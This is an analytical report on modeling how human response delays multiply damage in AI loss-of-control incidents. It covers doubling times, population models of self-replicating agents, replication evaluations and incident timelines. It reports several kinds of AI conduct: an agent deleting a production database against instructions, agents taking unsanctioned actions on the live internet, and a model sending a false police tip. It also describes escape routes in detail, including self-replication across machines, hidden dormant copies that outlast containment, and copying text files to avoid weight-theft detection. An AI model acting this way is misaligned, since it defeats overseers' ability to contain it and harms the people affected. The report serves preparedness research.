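# Modeling Human Response Lag Against Exponentially Growing Damage in AI Crises

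## Why delay matters when harm compounds

A response-lag model compares how fast compounding harm grows with how fast people can stop it. Epidemiologists use such models for infections, and computer scientists have used them for self-spreading programs. The AI version covers a crisis where an AI system has escaped human control and the damage keeps doubling, while the people responsible need weeks or months to notice, act, and take over the system's work. The central result is that delay multiplies damage. If damage doubles every 3 days, a response that takes 30 days leaves about 200 times as much damage as one that takes 7.

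### Loss of control

Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system that is causing harm. This is close to the definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* because his subject is catastrophe.

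The looser definition works better for modeling delay. The strict one excludes an incident that engineers end after three weeks at moderate cost, and such incidents are the most likely source of data. When control cannot be regained, there is no response time to measure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. A delay model can involve both, since an AI system that evades its operators causes the growing damage, and years of reliance help explain why people respond slowly.

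### Doubling time and the delay multiplier

The model tracks one quantity over time, the damage D(t). It might count compromised machines, active rogue agents or money lost. Growth is exponential when the damage added in each short interval is proportional to the damage already there, as when every compromised machine helps to attack others. In symbols,

D(t) = D0 × e^(rt)

where D0 is the starting damage and r is the growth rate, the fraction by which damage grows per unit of time while nothing slows it. The doubling time T is the time damage takes to double. Setting e^(rT) equal to 2 gives T = ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 divided by r. Epidemiologists use the same formula for infections; it appears, for instance, in *Early centralized isolation strategy for all confirmed cases of COVID-19*, a comparison of national policies.

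If damage doubles every 3 days, its continuous growth rate is about 0.23 per day. Because the growth compounds within each day, damage increases by about 26% daily. The 3-day doubling time is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, not an estimate for any particular AI system.

The response lag L is the time from when damage starts growing to when a response stops the growth, including the days before anyone notices a problem. During the lag, damage with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(L/T), called the delay multiplier.

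| Response lag | Doublings | Delay multiplier | 10 compromised machines become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 7 days | 2.3 | about 5 | about 50 |
| 14 days | 4.7 | about 25 | about 250 |
| 30 days | 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |

If the incident instead added a fixed number of machines each day, a 30-day lag would add ten times as many as a 3-day lag. Under doubling, the total after 30 days is 512 times the total after 3. Half of the 10,240 machines are compromised in the last 3 days, so a team that finishes its response on day 27 rather than day 30 halves the final count. On day 14, an investigator would find about 250 compromised machines, roughly 2.5% of the day-30 total, and could reasonably conclude that the problem was small.

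Neither L nor T means much without the other. A 30-day lag allows ten doublings if damage doubles every 3 days, but only one if it doubles monthly. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, attributed the difficulty of controlling the disease to its short doubling time and the long delay before interventions take effect. The formula assumes that nothing slows the growth during the lag. Real damage has a ceiling, such as the number of vulnerable machines, and will reach it if the lag is long enough.

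### Why human capacity may be slow to return

Containment stops the damage from growing, but it does not restore people's capacity to do the work that the AI system did. Rebuilding that capacity is called restoration, and it can take much longer than shutting the system down.

If a power company hands fault diagnosis to an AI system and has to switch the system off some years later, the engineers who used to diagnose faults will be out of practice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy, through sustained disuse, of a skill that a person once had. The skill erodes even though each act of delegation may be sensible. In principle, the remedy is simply to bring the practice back.

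But that remedy requires people who once had the skill, and preferably someone to teach the others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that in many fields people become experts by repeating narrow tasks, and organisations hand such routine work to AI most readily. Trainees stop arriving, and the remaining staff step in only for unusual cases and critical failures, without the feel for the system that routine work used to give them. Eventually the instructors leave too, and the written procedures describe a way of working that nobody follows any more.

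How easily an organisation notices this decline depends on what it measures. *AI as Teammate* treats deskilling as easy to detect, since people do worse on assessments they used to pass. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes firms that keep their output up while losing their capacity to recover, and discover the loss when something breaks. Both can be right, because a company that only counts finished work will miss the kind of decline that a hospital will see if it examines its doctors without the AI.

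Switching the system off does not reverse any of this. *AI Debris* (2026), a study of what failed AI systems leave behind, lists a shortage of skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and weakened confidence in human judgment. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work leaves people poorly equipped for the moments when they must intervene. Her argument implies a longer delay but gives no estimate of its length. Someone who stopped doing a task last month will pick it up again quickly, while a replacement for a retired specialist may need years of training, so a modeler has to estimate the delay separately for each kind of work.

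The prospect of slow restoration can also delay containment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to stop a system may still find it very hard to do so if it has no workable alternative. After containment, each further day without the service adds losses, perhaps large ones, but the original damage no longer doubles. If damage doubles every three days, a week spent arguing before containment over whether the organisation can manage without the system multiplies the damage by about five. Sienicki and Sienicki name independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make interruption less disruptive. Standby capacity, meaning trained people and working procedures kept ready before a crisis, can therefore shorten the response lag as well as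 the recovery.

### The argument from speed

The idea that AI might be too fast for people is common in writing on AI risk. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a short 2024 AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, compares the problem to stopping a car ("x-risk" means existential risk). The total stopping distance is the reaction distance, which the car covers before the driver brakes, plus the distance it covers while braking, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react.

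One argument is that advancing AI may change technology and society very rapidly. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them less control, including less ability to take ordinary safety measures such as noticing a problem and responding while it is small. The pace could become so high that people have almost no involvement. On this view, if people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by human standards.

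A delay model relies only on the middle part of this argument, the claim that people need time and that events may not leave them enough. The model assumes the harm, so it doesn't depend on how a future without human steering would turn out. Compounding also makes delay more dangerous than in the car comparison. A car at constant speed covers the same distance in every second the driver hesitates, whereas compounding damage is like a car that accelerates until the driver brakes.

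AI Impacts also lists counterarguments. Some dispute the existential conclusion but don't affect the calculation of how delay increases harm. For example, a claim that humanity will be destroyed carries a high burden of proof, and intentional steering may play little part in whether civilisations survive. Another counterargument is that the argument seems to support worry about a wide range of technologies. That breadth is closer to an advantage for a modeler, because it is why data on epidemics and computer worms are relevant to AI.

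The relevant objection to the model is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a shorter version of the speed argument and a similar reply, that the pace at which humans can participate is not fixed. This is a good objection, but the delay multiplier falls only if the lag shrinks by a larger proportion than the doubling time does. Suppose faster AI cuts the doubling time from 3 days to 1.5. A 14-day lag then multiplies damage by about 645, up from 25. If AI monitoring tools also cut the lag to 7 days, the multiplier returns to 25. Neither the speed argument nor a general belief that AI makes everything faster establishes whether the lag or the doubling time will shrink more.

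*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control, and it includes a controller that is too slow among the causes of losing control of an AI system. A controller that can't react as fast as feedback arrives has to act on predictions, which may be poor when the system is complex and fast. Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and for accidental ones he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people install beforehand. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, add that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Delay can then make the eventual response less likely to work,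 in addition to letting the damage grow.

### Control lag and what it leaves open

Sienicki and Sienicki give the timing problem a formula, which they call control lag:

τ_capability < τ_response

The left side of the inequality is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems. The right side is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. When the inequality holds, the next change arrives before the response to the last one is ready.

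Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this inequality does not establish that safeguards fail, or even that the gap between AI capabilities and human control is widening. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. For example, a company might update an AI agent every 30 days but need 60 days to assess each update. The inequality holds, but if the agent can only read a database and no update changes that permission, it still cannot modify the records. Sienicki and Sienicki see the danger in repeated lag, where developers deploy consequential changes before anyone can assess or constrain the effects, and they treat whether this happens as an empirical question.

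In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from a governance perspective. They want AI laboratories to publish how long each new generation of systems takes to build and how long an independent team needs to check it. They call the comparison a warning indicator and reject the idea that control is lost when the two times are equal. They are more concerned with whether unresolved findings about one generation pile up while the next is already in training.

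The same caution applies when the doubling time of harm, T, is shorter than the response lag, L. This comparison is related to the one using τ_capability but differs from it, because τ_capability measures the pace of change in the systems rather than the growth of harm. T < L means only that damage will more than double before the response stops it. With a 3-day doubling time and a 14-day lag, one compromised machine becomes about 25, which is a nuisance, while 10,000 become about 250,000. T < L holds in both cases, so it does not show how large the damage will be.

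### What a model of delay can do

A model of this kind works best for comparing responses. In the running example, cutting the lag from 14 days to 7 reduces the damage about fivefold. The reduction is the same whether the incident began with one machine or ten thousand, because the starting damage cancels out of the comparison. A planner can therefore use the result without knowing how the next incident will begin.

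The epidemic modeling paper *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak that starts with 100 exposed people, under a policy that adjusts restrictions in response to measured cases. One run used hospital test data that were 14 days old, and the other used rapid public test data that were 2 days old. The fresher data cut cumulative cases by 80% and lowered the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. The policy also reacted more strongly in the run with fresher data, since a shorter delay allows such a policy to be more aggressive. The 80% figure does not carry over to AI, but a model of AI crises can use the same method of holding the crisis fixed, changing the delay, and comparing the results.

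The assumed doubling time also deserves close scrutiny, because small changes in it have a large effect on the model's output. With a 30-day lag, damage grows by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every 3 days, about 180 if it doubles every 4 days, and almost 33,000 if it doubles every 2 days. Knowing this is useful before spending money on better estimates of other inputs, and it is a strong reason not to read the output as a forecast.

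A model like this cannot predict a crisis, because it starts when the damage starts and has no term for how likely that is. Experts disagree widely on the likelihood of severe loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines a real incident from 2026 in detail but does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Even for a crisis already under way, the inputs are hard to obtain. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats rogue behavior as an infection that passes between AI agents through the text they exchange, but it leaves the contact rates and the rates of recovery or containment to future experiments on connected groups of agents.

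## Choosing what to count as damage and why it would grow

Before calculating the effects of delay, a modeler has to decide which quantity D(t) stands for and what would make that quantity double. Depending on the incident, it may be better to count active agents, money, lives or lost services than compromised machines. The choice of quantity affects both the growth rate and what a response has to achieve to stop the growth.

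### Candidate measures

| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Active agents | Closest to the thing that multiplies | Outsiders can rarely count them, and an idle agent counts as much as a destructive one |
| Compromised machines | Security teams can often count them | One agent may occupy many machines |
| Money lost | Puts different kinds of harm on one scale | Estimates arrive late and people dispute them |
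| Lives lost | Records the gravest harm directly | Deaths may come long after their cause |
| Lost services | Shows what people have to do without | A service often fails all at once, so the count jumps |

The number of agents can differ greatly from the number of machines. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, researchers split one small model across 15 Android TV boxes because no single box had enough memory for it, so 15 machines made up one working system. The Alignment Forum post *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents that consist of a few small text files and rely on a language model for their thinking. These agents can copy themselves without copying the model's weights, the large files of numbers that a model needs to run, so a team that looked only for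 stolen weights would miss them.

The choice between measuring a stock and a flow also matters once someone intervenes. Active agents are a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, while money lost per day is a flow. Suppose a group of 10 agents doubles every 3 days and each agent costs its victims $100 a day. After 30 days there are 10,240 agents, the daily loss is about $1 million, and the total loss so far is about $4.4 million. While the growth lasts, all three figures double at nearly the same pace, so the choice makes little difference. But if engineers stop new agents from appearing after day 30 and leave the existing ones running, the agent count stays at 10,240, and someone tracking only that count would conclude that the damage had been contained. The victims would still lose about $1 million a day, and the total loss would double in a little over four days. To stop the total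 loss from growing, the engineers also have to remove the existing agents.

Counting agents or machines shows how far the cause of harm has spread, but the harm itself, measured in money, lives or services, may not grow at the same rate. For example, a hospital network might manage on spare equipment until an attacker has disabled 1,000 machines. An attack that starts with 10 machines and doubles every 3 days passes 1,000 on about day 20. Patients notice nothing for almost three weeks, and then the service fails. A modeler who counted lost services would record only zeros until that day and could not estimate a growth rate from them. A response on day 17 would save the service and one on day 23 would come too late, although the number of disabled machines grows at the same rate throughout.

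Harm can also grow exponentially at a different rate from its cause. If attackers reach the most valuable targets first, losses might rise only with the square root of the number of machines. If the number of machines doubled every 3 days, losses would then double every 6 days.

The safest course is to let D(t) count whatever multiplies, usually agents or machines, and to convert that count into money or lost services in a separate step. The conversion may be very rough, but a reader can see it and revise it without altering the growth rate.

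### What one number leaves out

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, places loss-of-control scenarios on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by keeping the AI system from causing more and by halting any harmful process it has already started. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

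They use the axes to distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop. One of their examples is a coding system that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade any changes.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

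The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted the figure for inflation. Losses that start at $1 million and double every 3 days would cross this boundary after about 31 days. So an incident may count as a deviation for a month and then become a bounded loss of control, with no change in how the AI system behaves.

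Two incidents with the same D can differ greatly in how much more damage they are likely to do. Both might have cost $10 million by day 10, but an engineer can end one by cancelling a password, while in the other the agents have hidden copies of themselves in places nobody has checked. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system may leave dormant copies on other devices and start up again when the restrictions relax, so he puts a separate threat neutralization stage between containment and recovery. A flat damage curve is therefore weak evidence that an incident is over.

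Stix and colleagues extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic impact. The scenarios had too little detail to calculate persistence separately, so the Apollo graph uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show events that are severe but brief, or mild but persistent. Stix and colleagues call economic impact an imperfect proxy and mention measures of health or wellbeing as possible alternatives.

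This shortcut is reasonable for their purpose, sorting scenarios into broad classes, but it would be a mistake in a delay model. Persistence is a major factor in the response lag L, so inferring it from the total cost would assume the relationship between delay and damage that the model is supposed to determine. It is better to let D stand for severity and estimate L from evidence about the response.

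The response also causes harm. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. In the most drastic, responders shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. If D counts only the damage the AI system does, such a shutdown appears harmless, and the model will always rank the fastest and crudest option best. A planner who compares a general shutdown on day 7 with a targeted one on day 14 has to add the harm each shutdown causes to the damage the AI system does under that option.

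### What would make damage compound

Damage compounds when existing damage produces more of it. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) describe a mechanism for this with AI. They borrow the idea from ecology that a population grows when additions outpace losses. They define a unit of the population as an active AI system that can help add more systems. Copying a model's weights or taking over a computer adds a unit only if it results in another active system, and a controlling agent and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. By this definition, the 15 TV boxes amount to at most one unit.

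In the simplest version each unit acts independently:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- N is the number of units, and dN/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- τ is the average time that an attempt to add units takes.
- q is the probability that one unit's attempt succeeds.
- κ is the average number of units that a successful attempt adds.
- μ is the fraction of existing units that the population loses during τ, for instance because someone shuts them down or their computing budget runs out.

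During each interval τ, the N units make N attempts, of which Nq succeed on average. These add κqN units, while μN units disappear. Both numbers are proportional to N, which is the condition for exponential growth. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, or in other words if

q > μ/κ

The growth rate is r = (κq − μ)/τ, so the doubling time is T = τ ln 2 / (κq − μ).

Suppose, using invented values, that an attempt takes one day, each success adds two units to the population, and the population loses 17% of its units per day. The population then grows only if the success probability exceeds 0.17/2, or 8.5%.

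| Success probability q | Growth rate r per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | Doubles every 3 days |
| 14% | 0.11 | Doubles every 6.3 days |
| 10% | 0.03 | Doubles every 23 days |
| 8% | −0.01 | Halves every 69 days |

The top row reproduces the running example. Halving the success probability from 20% to 10% makes the doubling time almost eight times as long, because r is the difference between two numbers and most of that difference disappears. Over a 30-day lag, the population would grow by a factor of about 2.5 instead of about 1,000. Defenders can also slow growth by removing more agents. With q still at 20%, raising daily losses from 17% to 34% increases the doubling time from 3 days to nearly 12, and the population shrinks if losses exceed 40%. In this model, defenders can therefore contain the population by removing agents faster than they can replace themselves, without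 having to catch them all at once.

The equation describes averages, which are a poor guide when there are very few units. A single escaped agent with good prospects may still get shut down before its first successful attempt.

### When a larger group can do what a small one cannot

The condition q > μ/κ does not contain N. If agents work independently, a thousand of them have the same prospects per head as ten. Crawley and Tanaka then consider agents that pool their efforts in one joint attempt per interval, with a success probability p(N) that depends on the size of the group:

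τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here a successful attempt adds κN units. Since p(N) rises with N, a small population may shrink while a larger population of identical agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

To obtain p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching sequences of actions. Each further step multiplies the work required, yet resolves only a constant fraction of the cases that still fail. Success therefore rises slowly with the total work. If the useful work is proportional to the number of agents, the result is

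p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is a group size that someone has tested, and p_ref is the success probability at that size. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, measures how much additional agents help. Every doubling of the group multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical population:

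N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds a success probability of 10%. Growth requires 20%, because μ/κ is 0.20. The value of β is 0.035. The expression in brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 agents. The laboratory would see its 16 agents die out and might conclude that the model was safe in this respect, although 500 copies of the same model would multiply.

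The agents would multiply slowly at first. If κ is 1, μ is 0.20 and an attempt takes a day (values chosen here to fit the example), a population of 1,000 grows at a pace that would double it in about 33 days. The doubling time falls to between 8 and 9 days at 10,000 agents and about 5 days at 100,000. Because the doubling time T shrinks as the damage grows, a modeler who measured it early and held it fixed would underestimate how much damage a delay adds.

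The threshold is extremely sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, working in groups of 1, 4 and 16 on a software security benchmark. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the model used. With everything else in the example unchanged, those values give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to about 88. Crawley and Tanaka stress that these values are only a consistency check. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the benchmark does not test whether agents can add units to a population.

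They don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They recommend that laboratories increase group size gradually and measure how success changes with it. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on security tasks cover at most 16.

### What the model assumes

Crawley and Tanaka hold μ constant, so the population always loses the same fraction of its members however large it becomes. This is one of the two assumptions that contribute most to continued growth. It is plausible for agents that use up their computing budgets at a steady rate, but less so for detection, since a thousand agents leave more traces than ten, and a defender who has found one agent knows what to look for. Crawley and Tanaka note that μ could depend on N in such cases.

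They also assume that nothing becomes scarce. With κ constant, the ten-thousandth agent finds computing power as easily as the tenth did. Real populations eventually run into shortages, and logistic or slower growth laws then describe them better than an exponential.

The collaborative version needs several more assumptions:

- A joint success adds units in proportion to the size of the group, as when one discovery gives every agent the same access. If each success made room for only five more agents, losses would eventually catch up with additions and the population would level off.
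- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows, and so do conditions outside it.
- κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the population cannot grow even if every attempt succeeds.
- Agents divide the work without much duplication, and coordinating them costs little.

Crawley and Tanaka examine the last of these. If useful work rises more slowly than the number of agents, in proportion to N^0.72, the threshold in their example rises from 463 to about 1,714 agents. If a bottleneck makes the total work level off, the threshold is about 550, but no population grows if β is below roughly 0.026. If crowding makes large groups less productive, the population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents and shrinks outside that range. The bottleneck and crowding figures also depend on an invented scale of 1,500 agents. I take the existence of a threshold more seriously than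 any of these numbers.

### Damage that does not compound

Many AI failures involve no such mechanism. When the coding system deleted the production database, the deletion was complete at once. A slow response prolonged the disruption, perhaps expensively, but the deletion did not cause other databases to be deleted.

Delay increases the damage from a constant leak, but only in proportion to its length. If a faulty agent exposes 1,000 customer records a day, each day of delay exposes another 1,000. A modeler who wrongly assumed that the damage compounds would greatly exaggerate the value of a fast response.

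Sometimes the number of harmful agents depends on how many agents people launch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cyber security challenge 122 times across several models in 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. At the same rate, 1,220 runs would have produced about 100 such cases. The total depended on how many runs the institute started, and a misbehaving run did not start another. Staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

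This case is easy to confuse with compounding when launches grow exponentially. If a company doubles the number of agents it runs every month and a fixed share of them misbehave, incidents also double every month, producing the same curve as a self-spreading population. If the company stops launching agents, incidents stop growing, whereas a self-spreading population keeps growing. Before choosing an exponential, a modeler should therefore ask whether growth would continue without new launches.

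### The evidence on self-replication

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 only partly answer whether real agents could satisfy q > μ/κ. They provide some evidence about how often attempts succeed, but very little about how quickly owners and security teams would remove the copies.

AISI tests models on simplified versions of tasks that self-replication would require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages and struggled to establish copies on new computers and keep them running. AISI judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* noted that the institute also had no evidence at that time of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

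A model that scores 60% on separate tasks could have a q far below 60%. If replication took four independent stages and a model passed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI says of its own tests that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but success on all of them does not guarantee that it can.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between completing individual steps and completing the whole task. It tested 21 model variants in a simulation where an automated process kept shrinking the service that the agent ran on, and the agent had to keep that service available. Eighteen variants launched at least one new instance in some trials, but only seven completed the full task by setting up a lasting replacement, and the best of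 them did so 70% of the time. Many of the others kept adding instances that the automated process then removed, so in Crawley and Tanaka's terms, their additions did not outpace their losses.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious still. Their review of the wider literature, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers models only up to mid-2025, and later results are stronger.

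In October 2026 Anthropic published tests of AI self-replication on a simulated network of eight machines. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence, though Anthropic estimated that a smaller model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also replicate from end to end in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps.

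Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the testing software had started the AI programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are fair objections to treating the result as a forecast, but the tests do show that a model can complete the sequence when conditions are easy. They don't show how far q would fall on defended machines, and growth from one machine to eight is only three doublings.

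Size is another obstacle. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. That raises μ. Size matters less for small models on poorly secured household devices, or for agents that copy only their text files. But those agents depend more on outside resources, so a provider could remove many of them at once by cutting off their access.

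Anthropic expects a self-copying AI built on small models to double its number of infected devices every few days. That is close to the 3-day doubling time in the running example, but it is a projection, and nobody has measured such growth in the wild. Anthropic also found that when small models could leave notes for later copies, success at a setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If something similar happened outside the laboratory, q would rise as the population spread, and a doubling time measured in the first few days would be too long for the following weeks.

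## Timing the human response

The response lag L is hard to estimate as a single number. Splitting it into stages makes it easier to estimate, because different people cause the delay in each stage and different records show how long it lasts.

### The stages of the lag

Five stages fill the time from the start of growth until it stops:

- **Detection** ends when a person or a monitoring tool first picks up a sign of the damage.
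- **Recognition** ends when the people responsible understand the sign, for example that an odd login comes from an AI agent copying itself and not from a careless employee.
- **Decision** ends when someone with the authority to do so orders a response.
- **Action** ends when responders have carried out the order.
- **Effect** ends when the growth stops. This can take a while even after responders have done everything right, as when computer owners were slow to install an available patch after the Code Red worm of 2001.

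*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* looks for causes of lost control in much the same places. Its control loop has a sensor, a controller with a model of the system and a rule for choosing actions, an actuator that carries them out, and the process under control. Any of these can fail outright as well as run late, so if the sensor misses the damage completely, the detection stage never finishes.

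Suppose an incident starts with 10 compromised machines and doubles every 3 days, and the stages have these invented lengths:

| Stage | Length | Ends on day | Compromised machines by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9 days | 9 | 80 |
| Recognition | 3 days | 12 | 160 |
| Decision | 4 days | 16 | about 400 |
| Action | 4 days | 20 | about 1,020 |
| Effect | 1 day | 21 | 1,280 |

Detection takes almost half the time but adds only 70 machines, while action adds more than 600. Slow detection still matters as much, day for day, as slow action, because saving a day in any stage ends growth a day earlier and cuts the final count by about 21%.

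### Which stages can overlap

Much of the work of responding can start early, although nobody can recognise a sign before it appears and responders usually need an order before they disconnect anything. If the four days of action consist of three days of preparation and one of execution, responders can prepare while managers are still deciding, which cuts the lag from 21 days to 18 and the final count from 1,280 to 640.

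Managers can also make the decision before the crisis, for example with a written rule that lets the engineer on duty disconnect an agent as soon as a defined sign appears. If this removes the decision stage and responders prepare during recognition, the lag is 14 days and the final count is about 250.

The effect stage needs some care when growth slows gradually. Total growth depends on the growth rate added up over time:

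D(t) = D0 × exp(∫ r(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

If the growth rate falls steadily from its full value to zero over six days, damage grows as much as it would in three days at the full rate. The modeler should count that stage as three days.

### What incident records show about detection

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, shut down the testing process responsible, and told the police on October 7, nine days after the discovery. The police called the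 "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Detection took up most of that time. Whether the last nine days count as part of the lag depends on who has to respond. Anthropic could stop its testing without involving the police, but the police could not warn their investigators until they knew the tip was false.

No human response was needed in this case. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the people who vet tips. A safeguard that is already running can stop one kind of harm before anyone detects it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this type of incident, describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

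Using 72 days directly in a model of compounding damage would be wrong. A single false tip can go unnoticed for months because it stays small, but damage that doubles every 3 days would double 24 times in 72 days, growing by a factor of about 17 million, and somebody would surely notice long before then.

For damage that compounds, it is better to estimate how large it must become before someone notices. If that size is D_det, the detection time is

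t_det = T × log2(D_det/D0)

With D0 = 10 and D_det = 80, this gives the 9 days in the table. If the doubling time were 1.5 days, detection would come after only 4.5 days, still at 80 machines. The other stages depend on how fast people work, so they would still take 12 days. That is enough time for eight doublings instead of four, and the final count would be 20,480 machines instead of 1,280.

Another case shows that keeping records does not guarantee detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In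 August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed. These included the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

The evidence of the January incident therefore sat in Anthropic's files for more than half a year. Incident records also leave out incidents that nobody has found yet, so an average detection time from known cases will probably be too short. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

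Records of the later stages, decision and action, can look much better. AISI's staff contained their 2026 testing incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. This is useful evidence about how quickly an institute can stop its own test, but weak evidence about how quickly anyone could stop an agent running on thousands of strangers' machines.

### Drills and expert estimates

Drills are the best way to time decision and action. They provide little information about detection time, because the organisers supply the alarm and participants who expect a crisis will recognise one sooner. A modeler should usually treat drill times as lower bounds on real response times.

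The research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence). Participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Timing their discussion would give an estimate of how long the committee needs once it meets. In a real crisis, officials would also need time to realise that the committee should meet, assemble its members and brief them.

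*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are privately rehearsing scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts finance, telecommunications or utilities. Data on how long each stage of the response took in these exercises would help a modeler estimate the lag.

Where drills and records are missing, the modeler has to ask experts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats of unknown form and timing. People from these fields could give low, likely and high estimates of how long each stage would take.

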